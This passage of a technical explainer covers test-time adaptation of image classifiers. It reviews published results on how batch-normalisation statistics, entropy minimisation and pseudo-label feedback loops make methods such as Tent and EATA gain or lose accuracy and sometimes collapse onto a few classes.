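where the $d^2$ term is the price of trusting an old value and the $\sigma^2$ term is the price of trusting a small sample. (Both terms appear in a bound that Schneider and colleagues prove, with others for the variance.) The sum is smallest at $N = \sigma^2/d^2$. A shift of half a standard deviation calls for $N=4$, a shift of a tenth calls for $N=100$, and no shift at all calls for an infinite $N$, which means leaving the model alone. So no single setting suits both heavy noise and nearly clean images. Plain replacement beats the stored mean only if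 $d$ exceeds $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

Schneider and colleagues also measured how $N$ affects ResNet-50. The figures below are mean corruption errors on ImageNet-C (lower is better). The source model's error is 76.7%.

| Images per batch | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |
| 4 | 81.1% | 67.5% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
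| 128 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 61.6% |

With one image and $N=1$, the network made more mistakes than AlexNet, whose error score is 100% by definition. With one image and $N=16$, it made fewer mistakes than the source model. The best $N$ also rose with the batch size, from 16 for one image to 128 for 64 images. The formula for the mean doesn't predict this rise, so the formula is only a rough guide to setting $N$.

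Sampling noise can't explain every drop in accuracy, either. When Schneider and colleagues adapted a ResNet-152 from SimCLRv2, a framework that trains networks largely without labels, its mean corruption error rose from 63.7% to 64.2%. They used batches of 4,096 images, for which $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is below $0.02\sigma$.

### Small batches

Niu et al. (2023) ran Tent on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise in batches of 1 to 64, three times for each size. On a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, accuracy fell sharply when batches had fewer than eight images. At severity 5, it dropped from 28.7% with ordinary batches to 0.1% with single images. Across all 15 corruptions at severity 5, Tent and EATA both averaged 0.1% with single images, no better than guessing, while the source model averaged 18.0%.

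These runs don't isolate the effect of the statistics, because Niu and colleagues included no BN-adapt result. Tent also updates the weights up to 50,000 times when it receives one image at a time, compared with about 780 times with batches of 64. The mean corruption error of 117.8% in the table above gives some evidence of the statistics' separate effect. It involves no weight updates, so poor statistics can severely reduce accuracy even without entropy minimisation.

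The statistics for a small batch can come partly from other images. Schneider and colleagues report that a running average over successive test images came close to the accuracy of full adaptation, even when the images arrived one at a time. This works well while the corruption stays the same. But if the corruption changes from fog to noise, the average still reflects fog until enough noisy images have arrived.

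In August 2026, Guha Majumdar and Saha published a test with less extreme batches. They used the same WideResNet-28-10 as in their full grid and tested it on six CIFAR-10-C corruptions at severities 3 and 5: snow, fog, contrast, JPEG compression, motion blur and Gaussian noise. The source model averaged 68.51% accuracy on these images.

| Images per batch | BN-adapt | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|
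| 32 | 82.27% | 83.82% | 82.28% |
| 128 | 83.35% | 85.06% | 83.39% |
| 512 | 83.62% | 84.77% | 83.80% |

BN-adapt's accuracy rose with batch size in all 12 combinations of corruption and severity. It gained 1.08 points from the first fourfold increase in batch size and 0.27 from the next, exactly a quarter as much. The gain would shrink by this ratio if the accuracy lost to noise were proportional to the squared error of a batch mean, $\sigma^2/n$, though with only three batch sizes the match could be luck. If the relationship holds, noisy statistics lower accuracy by about 1.4 points at 32 images and 0.2 points at 200.

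The loss on mild brightness was 0.79 points with batches of 200, which looks too large to come from sampling noise alone. Brightness may be more sensitive than the six corruptions in this test. Guha Majumdar and Saha varied the batch size only at severities 3 and 5, so their results don't show whether bigger batches would remove the losses at severity 1, though this would be easy to test.

Tent's average accuracy, by contrast, peaked at a batch size of 128 images, and in 7 of the 12 combinations accuracy fell slightly between 128 and 512. On contrast at severity 5, it went from 88.38% to 87.79%. Larger batches give Tent fewer updates, with 10,000 images producing 79 in batches of 128 but only 20 in batches of 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that better statistics may trade off against fewer updates, but they didn't vary the number of updates separately, so they don't claim to know the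 cause. Even the lowest accuracy in the table is more than 13 points above the source model's, so although batches of 32 are less accurate than larger ones on this network, adapting with them is still far better than not adapting.

### Batches that mix corruptions

Using more images doesn't help if they come from different distributions. Suppose a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on noisy images, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on foggy images. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 3 and, partly because the two groups' means differ, a standard deviation of 3. A channel value of 8 on a noisy image should be normalised to 1, but the batch statistics give 1.67. A value of 2 on a foggy image should also be normalised to 1, but they give −0.33. Increasing the batch to 10,000 images in the same proportions would make the estimates of the combined mean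 and standard deviation more precise, but it wouldn't correct these errors.

In a 2020 control experiment, Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C into one mixed set and applied BN-adapt to a ResNet-50. Its error was 60.9%, against 61.1% without adaptation. When applied to each corruption and severity separately, BN-adapt had reduced error by 11.5 points. Mixing removed almost all of this benefit, but it didn't make the network less accurate than it was without adaptation.

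Tent did much worse on the mixed stream that Niu and colleagues used in 2023, where its accuracy at severity 5 was 2.3%. They name batch normalisation as a key obstacle and argue that each distribution should have its own statistics. This is a sound explanation of why the benefit disappears, but a weak one of why accuracy fell as low as 2.3%, because EATA also normalises with batch statistics and reached 26.8% on the same stream, 8.8 points above the source model. Together with the 2020 control, this suggests that most of Tent's loss came from how it changed the weights on mixed batches.

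### Batches dominated by a few classes

Even a large batch with a single corruption can give misleading statistics if all its images come from one class. The fur channel, for example, has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 over all classes, and an average of 6 on dogs. With the stored statistics, a typical dog comes out as $(6-2)/2 = 2$, a strong response. In a batch of only dogs, the mean is 6, and subtracting it removes the strong fur response that the images share. The same dog then comes out as 0, the value that an average image over all classes gets with the stored statistics.

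Schneider and colleagues were aware of this, and in the notes on their code they tell users to shuffle the test images so that the statistics average over classes. Benchmark images can be shuffled, but a delivery robot has to classify images as its camera records them, which could mean ten minutes of a corridor and then a car park.

Niu and colleagues measured this effect using streams of 1,000 steps. Each step had 100 images and favoured a different ImageNet class. They varied the ratio of the favoured class's probability to that of any other class. At a ratio of 1,000, about half of the images in each step come from the favoured class, and at an infinite ratio all of them do, so the images arrive in class order. Tent's accuracy on the batch-normalised ResNet-50 fell steeply as the ratio rose, at both severity 3 and severity 5.

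When severity 5 images were fully sorted by class, Tent averaged 2.1% accuracy over the 15 corruptions and EATA 0.9%, compared with 18.0% for the source model. EATA had coped with mixed corruptions, so its failure here suggests a cause it shares with Tent, most likely the batch statistics. The paper doesn't include a BN-adapt run, which would have shown whether they were the cause.

A year earlier, in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) grouped images into batches by class and ran Tent at three learning rates. Entropy fell as intended, but accuracy collapsed at two of the rates. Tent takes its statistics from the batch at every learning rate, so the size of the weight updates must also have mattered in this test.

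Boudiaf and colleagues also tuned Tent's settings on each of 12 scenarios and tested them on all the others. In the worst case, Tent scored 66 points below the source model, and the damage was greatest on class-ordered and class-imbalanced streams. Tent's performance after tuning on shuffled images is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on video.

Boudiaf and colleagues' method, LAME, corrects only the output probabilities and leaves the network and its stored statistics unchanged. For each batch, it looks for new probabilities that stay close to the source model's while giving similar labels to images with similar features. In a class-ordered batch, images with similar features usually belong to the same class, so LAME benefits from the ordering that harms Tent. It carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Boudiaf and colleagues report higher average accuracy than both the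 source model and earlier methods over seven datasets and five network designs. LAME can still lower accuracy, as its loss of 1.2 points on mild fog with a ResNet-50 showed.

NOTE, which Gong and colleagues published in 2022, can still update the statistics, but only conditionally. *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) describes the method as comparing each test image's statistics with the stored ones and using a threshold on the distance between them to determine whether to update.

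### Group and layer normalisation

Some networks use group or layer normalisation, which compute the mean and variance within one image instead of across a batch. Group normalisation computes them over groups of channels, and layer normalisation, the usual choice in vision transformers, computes them over all the features at once. Neither stores statistics from training, so BN-adapt has nothing to replace, and other images in the batch can't distort the calculation.

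The next table gives Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Most figures come from the 2023 paper by Niu and colleagues, but the column for separate corruptions comes from *Adapt in the Wild*, a 2025 extension by Niu and several of the same colleagues.

| Network | Source model | Separate corruptions | Single images | Class order | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
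| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0% | 42.6% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6% | 24.9% | 21.5% | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| ViT-Base, layer normalisation | 29.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 16.5% |

Tent fails badly on the batch-normalised network when images arrive one at a time or sorted by class, but under the same conditions it loses less than a point of accuracy on the transformer and about three points on the group-normalised ResNet. This strongly supports the view that distorted batch statistics cause those two failures. The adapted group-normalised network is less accurate than its source model in every column, even when the corruptions are kept separate, because Tent tends to make it collapse.

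When corruptions are mixed, Tent is less accurate than the source model on all three networks, including the two that use no batch statistics. At severity 3, mixing lowered Tent's accuracy by 18.3 points on the batch-normalised ResNet and 22.7 points on the group-normalised one, but raised it by 1.1 points on the transformer. The claim that group normalisation makes adaptation more stable on mixed streams rests mainly on results from another method, test-time training (TTT), which updates the network on an extra task such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. At severity 5, mixing lowered TTT's accuracy by 16.6 points with batch normalisation but only 1.6 points with group normalisation.

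A transformer differs from a ResNet in far more than its normalisation, which weakens the comparison. The two ResNets are a fairer pair, but they are public models that were trained separately, and their source accuracies already differ by 12.6 points.

Giving up batch normalisation can also lower accuracy. Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation and measured a mean corruption error of 72.4% on ImageNet-C. The batch-normalised network had an error of 76.7% without adaptation and 62.2% with BN-adapt. Batch normalisation with fresh statistics was therefore the better choice for images that arrive in large batches with one corruption at a time. On their mixed set, the group-normalised network did better, with an error of 57.3% against 60.9% for BN-adapt.

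For batch-normalised networks, *Adapt in the Wild* repeats the 2023 results to the decimal place, so it does not independently confirm them. It adds a harder test for the other two networks, using class-ordered images from all 15 corruptions in succession with no reset in between. Tent averaged 0.4% on the group-normalised ResNet and 2.3% on the transformer, compared with 22.0% and 47.3% when it was reset for each corruption. EATA also fell below the source model on both networks, with 23.1% and 15.7%. These networks don't use batch statistics, so the damage must have built up in the weights.

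## Why does minimising entropy help at first and hurt later?

The weight updates that cause this damage often raise accuracy before they lower it. When Press and colleagues ran ETA on the four ImageNet-C corruptions reserved for tuning, accuracy at every severity peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, then fell more slowly than it had risen. ETA used the same update rule throughout, so that rule has to account for both the rise and the fall.

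### The gradient of entropy

With two classes, A and B, a network needs only one output number, the logit $z$. The probability of A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the network predicts A when $z$ is positive and B when it is negative. The derivative of the entropy $H$ with respect to $z$ is

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = \frac{dH}{dp}\cdot\frac{dp}{dz} = -\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot p(1-p) = -z\,p(1-p)$$

because $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is $z$ itself. The table compares this with the derivative of the usual training loss (cross-entropy), which depends on the correct label.

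| $z$ | $p$ | Entropy | Training loss, A correct | Training loss, B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.20 | −0.27 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.21 | −0.12 | +0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +0.98 |

Gradient descent moves $z$ against the sign of the derivative, so minimising entropy raises $z$ in all three rows, whichever class is correct. If $z$ is −2, the derivative is +0.21 and $z$ falls further. Each step therefore strengthens the current prediction. The derivative is largest in magnitude when $p$ is about 0.82 and shrinks as the prediction becomes certain.

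With more classes, the derivative of entropy with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $-p_k(\ln p_k + H)$, so a minimisation step raises every logit whose probability exceeds $e^{-H}$. *CAMA* proves that the top logit rises most. For the earlier uncertain prediction of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, $e^{-H}$ is 0.34. The second class's logit rises about a sixth as much as the top class's, but its probability barely changes. Nearly all of the top class's gain in probability comes from the third class. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) describes the objective as maximising only the top label's probability, which is close to what happens here.

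If each image had its own adjustable logit, none of this would affect accuracy, because no prediction would ever change. But all images share the same weights. In a simple linear classifier with $z = w \cdot x$, a step of size $\eta$ on image $a$ changes the logit of image $b$ by

$$\eta\, z_a\, p_a(1-p_a)\,(x_a \cdot x_b)$$

Suppose $a$ has a logit of 2 and $b$ has a logit of −0.3. Image $a$ pushes the classifier towards class A with a strength of 0.21, and $b$ pushes it towards class B with a strength of 0.07. If their feature vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity above 0.35, the combined update raises $b$'s logit, and after enough steps the prediction for $b$ can switch to A.

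Changing the prediction for $b$ from B to A corrects a mistake without using a label if A is the right class, but introduces an error if B is. Entropy minimisation works rather like a vote among similar images, in which a fairly confident prediction outweighs an uncertain one. This raises accuracy when similar images mostly belong to the same class and the winning class is usually correct.

Minimising entropy makes predictions more certain, but not necessarily correct. A network that gives every image the same label with complete certainty has zero entropy, as does one that is certain and always right. *ZeroSiam* (2025) identifies two shortcuts to low entropy. The first is to enlarge the logits. With two classes, for example, doubling a logit of 2 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.98, but the predicted label and accuracy stay the same. The second, called collapse, is to align all the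 logits with one dominant class.

### Learning from wrong answers

Wang and colleagues justified Tent partly by noting that confident predictions are more often correct. If that were the main reason it works, most of the benefit should come from correctly classified images. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested this by removing those images.

They took ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 and held some out to measure accuracy. From the rest they made several adaptation sets. One contained all the images, another left out every image the model initially classified correctly, and others left out images whose correct label was among the model's top 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 guesses. They ran Tent on each set for 1,000 updates and measured accuracy on the held-out images.

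When Tent adapted to the full set of images, accuracy rose by 12.38 percentage points. Without the correctly classified images, it still rose by 10.50 points, about 85% as much, even though every prediction Tent reinforced had started out wrong. With only images whose correct label was outside the top ten guesses, the gain was 7.88 points.

The removed images were also the ones a confidence filter would have kept. These correctly classified images made up 45% of the set and had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set. Removing low-entropy images instead of correctly classified ones gave similar results.

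This doesn't necessarily conflict with the gain that Niu and colleagues got from EATA's uncertainty filter. They measured that gain at severity 5, and an image can be useful without being the most useful one available. The 2024 experiment is good evidence that correct predictions aren't necessary for a gain at moderate severity, but it doesn't show that filtering is pointless at higher severities.

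Wrong answers may help because all the images had the same kind of noise. A change in the scales $\gamma$ that makes the network less sensitive to speckle could help it with every noisy picture, including pictures whose own predictions it pushes in the wrong direction. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the final benefit. Press and colleagues looked for the mechanism in the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each image just before the final classifier.

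### Tighter clusters in the wrong place

Researchers ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 updates on each of many corrupted datasets. They divided each run at its peak accuracy into a rising phase and a falling phase. In each phase, they measured two properties of the embeddings, using 16 broad categories that cover about a fifth of ImageNet's images.

The Silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into 16 clusters. For each image, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other images in its cluster and $b$ its mean distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

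$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over images. An image with $a=2$ and $b=5$ scores 0.6, and tightening its cluster until $a=1$ raises the score to 0.8. Since k-means uses no labels, a tight cluster that mixes cats and dogs can score as well as a cluster of cats alone.

Shift distance measures whether the clusters are still in the right place. For each category, Press and colleagues computed the mean embedding of clean ImageNet validation images, which stand in for the training images. They then paired each cluster centre with one of these means so that the average distance within pairs was as small as possible, and used that average as the Shift distance.

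The Silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases in both phases. In the first phase, the clusters stayed close to the clean means, and larger increases in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). In the second phase, the clusters kept getting tighter but drifted away from the clean means, and greater drift went with greater loss of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). Clustering alone therefore can't explain why accuracy first rises and then falls. The final classifier is fixed, and its boundaries between classes suit the positions of the training images. Pulling stray images into clusters tends to correct mistakes as long as the clusters stay near those positions, but if a whole cluster moves too far, the boundaries no longer fit it.

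The correlation of −0.79 is strong but doesn't prove that drift causes the loss of accuracy. A harder corruption could produce large updates that move the embeddings and separately damage the network's features. Embeddings can also move away from the clean means by growing longer, without crossing a decision boundary. The pairing ignores labels, so a cluster of mostly cat images could be near the mean for dogs and still have a small Shift distance. A more direct test would hold the clusters near the clean means during a long run and check whether accuracy still falls.

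Press and colleagues also compare the process to expectation–maximisation, a clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the clusters to fit their assigned points. A network's predictions resemble the first step, and its weight update resembles the second. In ordinary clustering the points stay still, but a weight update moves the embeddings. In a simulation with movable points, good starting centres led to the right clusters, while displaced centres produced clusters that looked good at first but ended up mixing the classes.

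### A model with two adjustable numbers

The appendix to the RDumb paper has a smaller example in which the same classifier either settles at high accuracy or loses it, depending only on the noise. Press and colleagues drew points from two equally common classes, centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and turned the whole picture by 45 degrees so that both coordinates carried information about the class. Their classifier normalises the two coordinates, multiplies each by a scale, and adds them with fixed weights:

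$$z = w_1\gamma_1 u_1 + w_2\gamma_2 u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the normalised coordinates. They trained it with labels on clean points. The "corruption" then rotated the points by 20 degrees and added random noise, mostly at nearly a right angle to the line between the classes. Along its main direction, the noise had a variance of 4 in the moderate case and 25 in the strong case, for a typical size of 2 or 5. Everything else was the same.

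Tent could adjust only $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Raising both in proportion makes the classifier more confident but doesn't change any predicted label. Changing their ratio tilts the line that separates the two classes, which can turn correct predictions into wrong ones or the reverse.

With moderate noise, the scales settled at a ratio that gave high accuracy. With strong noise, they passed through the region of high accuracy and ended where both entropy and accuracy were low.

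Entropy is low whenever $z$ is far from zero, whatever the cause. The class centres are 1 unit from the middle, while strong noise typically moves a point by 5. A classifier that relies on the noise therefore puts $z$ far from zero for most points and makes confident predictions. But the noise carries no information about the class, so a classifier that used only the noise would be right about half the time. In the strong case, minimising entropy moved the classifier through the accurate setting and past it, because entropy was lower further on.

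The late loss in the example can't come from small batches, class order or a shifting stream, because every update used all 300,000 points, the classes were balanced, and the corruption never changed. The classifier also didn't collapse to one class. The points are centred on zero and the classifier has no offset, so it always gives each label to about half of them. Accuracy can therefore fall late in a run without any of these problems, including the single-class predictions that Niu and colleagues observed. The two-dimensional model doesn't explain those predictions.

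It does predict that the adjustable weights keep growing over a long run. Press and colleagues checked this by running ETA without resets on a ResNet-50, using their medium-difficulty streams. The weights grew in every layer, but the growth became visible only well after accuracy had collapsed. The growth therefore comes too late to serve as a warning, and it probably didn't start the decline.

Press and colleagues conclude that regularising the weights isn't enough to avoid collapse. The timing only weakly supports this, because weights can change in harmful ways without growing. For example, moving the two scales from (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.75) tilts the classifier considerably but barely changes their overall size. EATA's penalty resists such a change because it acts on distance from the source weights. On the same streams, EATA averaged 35.4% accuracy, while ETA, which lacks the penalty, averaged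 1.1%. The penalty evidently helped this network a great deal, but it doesn't always suffice, since EATA lost accuracy on a vision transformer.

Some real networks seem to behave like the moderate-noise case. Tent still hadn't collapsed after 100 million images from a repeating stream of CIFAR-10-C's severity-5 corruptions. Press and colleagues call CIFAR-10 an outlier for entropy minimisation. When they tracked individual predictions during adaptation on CIFAR-10-C, no more than five per dataset changed on average. If the images already form well-separated groups, tightening those groups changes little. The late decline is a risk on ImageNet-sized problems, but long adaptation doesn't always cause it.

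### Damage that exists before adaptation

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure can start before the first update, when corruption merges the clusters of different classes. The classifier's boundaries don't move, so it assigns many images from other classes to one class. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster as if it were a single group.

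The clearest example is a group-normalised ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C fog at severity 5. Before adaptation, the network labelled 25.5% of the images "geyser", although only 0.2% were geysers. After adaptation, it labelled 99.3% of the images "geyser". With Gaussian noise at severity 3, no class had an unusual share of the predictions before adaptation, and the network remained stable.

Nielen and colleagues also adapted a tumour classifier trained on tissue images from one hospital to images from others. At one hospital, the share of images it classified as normal rose from 85.0% to 100%, though only half were normal. At another, the share fell from 62.8% to 52.4%, close to the true 49.8%. Entropy minimisation therefore worsened a large bias and almost removed a smaller one, as expected if the outcome depends on which answer prevails among similar images. Two hospitals are too few to show how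 large a bias has to be before it grows.

The group also intervened on the bias directly, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. They changed Tent's loss so that each predicted class had equal weight, however many images the model assigned to it. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the group-normalised ResNet-50 then averaged 48.8% accuracy, compared with 32.2% for ordinary Tent and 31.4% for the source model. The imbalance therefore contributes to the failure, but it may not be the root cause in general, because the two-dimensional example loses accuracy without any imbalance.

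This is more a revision of the two-phase account than a refutation. Press and colleagues had already noted that a bad starting point could lead to the wrong clusters. But their account describes adaptation that starts from a good point and later goes wrong, and on severe fog the starting point is already bad. A user who expects a few hundred safe updates before any decline could be mistaken.

Corruption also makes CLIP's image embeddings bunch together before any adaptation. Adachi and colleagues measured this with a loss that is higher when the embeddings are spread less evenly over the available space. The loss rose from 0.513 on clean ImageNet photographs to an average of 0.715 on ImageNet-C. They interpret the bunching as lost information about the images, which makes confidence a poor guide under severe corruption.

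*CAMA* adds a mathematical reason why adaptation can't recover by itself if the images bunch together too much. Suppose every image in a batch has the same top class, and let $L$ be the batch's average entropy. The average probability of that class is then at least $e^{-L}$, which is 37% when $L$ is 1 and 90% when $L$ is 0.1. Entropy minimisation raises the top logit most, so as it lowers $L$, the images keep the same top class and the average probability of that class approaches 100%.

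However, features move differently in different networks. In the 2024 experiments on a ResNet-50, cluster centres moved apart during adaptation, while in the CLIP experiments in *CAMA*, entropy minimisation moved the image features closer together. The exact form of the drift that Press and colleagues found may therefore be specific to networks like theirs. The possibility of a bad minimum is more general. According to the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), Duan and colleagues (2025) showed in theory and in experiments that entropy minimisation can be degenerate.

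### Auxiliary tasks have the same weakness

Test-time training uses an auxiliary task whose labels can be generated automatically. In rotation prediction, for example, a program rotates each image, so the correct angle is always known. The network must be trained on both tasks before use, whereas entropy minimisation works on an ordinary trained classifier and, as Press and colleagues point out, avoids having to balance two losses.

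Known rotation labels don't guarantee better classification. Let $g_{\text{main}}$ be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the shared weights, and $g_{\text{aux}}$ that of the rotation loss. After a small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the rotation loss, the classification loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{main}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{main}} \cdot g_{\text{aux}}$$

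A small gradient step on the rotation loss also lowers the classification loss if the dot product of the two losses' gradients is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative. Suppose a model has two weights, with a classification gradient of (1, 2) and a rotation gradient of (3, 1). The dot product is 5, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the classification loss by about 0.05. If corruption changes the rotation gradient to (3, −2), the dot product becomes −1, and a step with the same learning rate raises the classification loss by about 0.01.

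*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this condition. For a smooth, convex classification loss, a suitably small step on the auxiliary task lowers the classification loss on that image if the product exceeds a positive threshold and the gradients are bounded. Deep networks aren't convex, so the theorem can guide expectations for them but doesn't guarantee the result.

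In thick fog, for example, a network might learn to tell which way up a photograph is from the brighter sky, without recognising anything in it. Its rotation error would fall while the features it needs for classification stayed the same or got worse. *TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) reported that test-time training can lower accuracy when the shift is severe.

The same condition applies to entropy. On a single misclassified image, the entropy step raises the wrong logit, whereas training with the label would lower it. In the 2024 experiment on wrong answers, updates from such images still helped the network classify other images, so the entropy and classification gradients must have agreed often enough across the set. Checking that agreement requires the correct labels, which a deployed model doesn't have.

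## How do a model's own mistakes lead it to predict only a few classes?

A deployed model receives no labels, so nothing corrects a harmful update. The altered weights then produce the predictions used for the next update, and mistakes can accumulate. If the model keeps wrongly predicting the same class, it eventually collapses to predicting only a few classes.

### How the loop runs

Take a classifier with ten equally common classes, and suppose that fog makes pictures of many things look slightly like ships at sea.

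1. The fog adds a similar pale haze to every picture, and the source model labels too many of them "ship".
2. The adaptation method trains on those predictions, either directly as pseudo-labels or through entropy, whose gradient pushes each image towards its top class.
3. All images share the same weights, so the update strengthens the link between haze and "ship".
4. The pictures in the next batch are hazy too, so more of them come out as "ship", and with more confidence.
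5. The next update starts from these worse weights and trains on more false ships than before.

Mistakes spread evenly over many classes do less harm. Updates that teach the model to link haze with "ship" are largely cancelled out by equally strong updates that link haze with "frog", so the loop starts only when the mistakes favor one class.

The next table uses invented numbers. The model starts by predicting "ship" twice as often as any other label, and each round of updates squares that ratio.

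| Rounds of updates | "Ship" labels for each label of any other class | Share labelled "ship" | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18% | 92% |
| 1 | 4 | 31% | 79% |
| 2 | 16 | 64% | 46% |
| 3 | 256 | 97% | 13% |

The last column comes from counting. Only 10% of the pictures show ships, so every "ship" label beyond that 10% must be wrong. A ratio of exactly 1 would stay at 1, but a ratio of 1.1 would pass 2 after three rounds and then follow much the same path. Real networks don't follow a fixed rule like this, and adaptation can also shrink a bias, as it did at one of the two hospitals described earlier.

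Such a loop can turn small initial differences into large ones, and some published results fit that pattern. In 2023, Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a vision transformer with ImageNet-C images at severity 5, sorted by class. Without adaptation, the model's accuracy was 9.4% on Gaussian noise, 8.3% on impulse noise and 6.7% on shot noise, three closely related corruptions. Tent raised accuracy on the first two to 32.7% and 34.6%, but lowered it on shot noise to 1.4%.

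### A two-class model of collapse

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, reduced the loop to a classifier simple enough to analyse, and used the analysis to design an adaptation method called PeTTA. Each "image" is a single number. Numbers in class 0 follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean $\mu_0$, and those in class 1 follow another with mean $\mu_1$. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class, starting with the correct values, and picks the class whose curve makes the number more likely. After each batch, it moves each class's stored mean a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the average of the numbers it has just assigned to that class, and updates the variance similarly.

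Hoang and colleagues imitate a difficult stream by flipping some correct "class 1" labels to "class 0". They write $\epsilon$ for the share of images labelled 0 that belong to class 1. They call this the false negative rate, although that term usually means the share of class 1 images labelled 0. They formally assume only that the true shares of the classes, $p_0$ and $p_1$, never change. Their proofs also require every image labelled 1 to be correct and the mislabelled images to be a random sample of class 1, whereas an ordinary classifier mislabels mostly the images near the boundary.

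Under these assumptions, every class 0 image gets the label 0, and those images make up $1-\epsilon$ of all the images with that label. The total share labelled 0 is therefore

$$\hat p_0 = \frac{p_0}{1-\epsilon}$$

With equally common classes, this is 62.5% when $\epsilon$ is 0.2, 83% when it is 0.4, and 100% when it is 0.5. So the model is fully collapsed exactly when $\epsilon$ reaches $p_1$. A second result shows that the curve for class 0 then widens and shifts until its stored mean and variance match those of all the data together.

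The main theorem concerns how the stored mean of class 0 drifts. Let $D$ be the distance between $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and let $d_t$ be the distance from the expected stored mean of class 0 to $\mu_1$ after step $t$. Then

$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le \alpha\, p_0 \left(D - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right)$$

When the bracket is negative, the stored mean of class 0 moves towards class 1. Suppose the true means are 0 and 2 and $\epsilon$ stays at 0.1. At the start, $d$ is 2 and the bracket is $2 - 2/0.9$, or −0.22, so the stored mean moves. When $d$ reaches 1.8, the bracket is zero and the stored mean stops at 0.2 instead of 0. A constant error rate therefore causes a limited distortion.

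Collapse requires $\epsilon$ to keep rising, and the theorem doesn't explain why it would. The paper derives a condition for collapse, $\epsilon_t > 1 - d_{t-1}/D$ over a long enough period, but this inequality alone isn't enough. With equally common classes, a constant $\epsilon$ of 0.3 satisfies it at every step, yet the stored mean only approaches 0.6 and the model still labels 29% of images as class 1. Hoang and colleagues add that $\epsilon$ must never fall and must approach $p_1$, but by the formula for $\hat p_0$ these conditions already amount to collapse. The proofs show how a model's parameters follow rising errors, but not how the altered parameters produce more errors, which is the other half of the loop.

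The evidence for that half comes from a simulation by Hoang and colleagues. They drew 6,000 numbers from two equally common classes with means 0 and 2 and variance 1, fed them to the classifier in batches of ten, and flipped 10% of the correct class 1 labels in each batch. Because the two classes overlap, the classifier makes some mistakes even without the flips. With its correct starting values, these mistakes and the flips together give an $\epsilon$ of about 22%. During adaptation, $\epsilon$ rose until the two clusters had merged into one, with the mean and variance that the theory predicts. The same classifier without flips settled close to the true distribution. Since the runs differed only in the flips, the flips caused the collapse, and the classifier's own updates must have amplified them.

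In the simulated collapse, the stored curve for class 1 probably moved too, although the proofs keep it fixed at its original mean of 2 and variance of 1. In the proofs, class 0 ends with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. With those curves, any number between about 1.2 and 4.8 is more likely under class 1, and nearly half of the data falls in that range, so the model would not assign everything to class 0.

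Once the classifier stops assigning label 1 to anything, it can't recover by itself, because it updates a class only when it assigns something to that class. Hoang and colleagues conclude that the only remedy then is to restore all the source parameters.

### From two curves to a network

The theory describes the pattern seen in deep networks but is much less useful for prediction. In the two-class model, the stored location of a class moves towards the images. Tent keeps a network's final classifier fixed, so the features of the images move towards the class instead. Each class in the two-class model also has its own parameters, whereas classes in a network share parameters, so an update that makes the network predict "ship" more often can also change its outputs for images of frogs. Users can't rely on the inequality to predict when a particular ResNet will collapse, especially because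 $\epsilon$ can't be measured without labels.

Hoang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real network using RoTTA, a method that trains a slowly changing copy of the model on its pseudo-labels and keeps a small store of test images, balanced by pseudo-label. They ran it 20 times over the severity-5 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, with images of the same class arriving close together. Its error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last, compared with 43.5% for the source model. By then the network labelled nearly every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". The balancing evidently didn't prevent this, perhaps because wrong pseudo-labels can leave the store unbalanced in its true classes.

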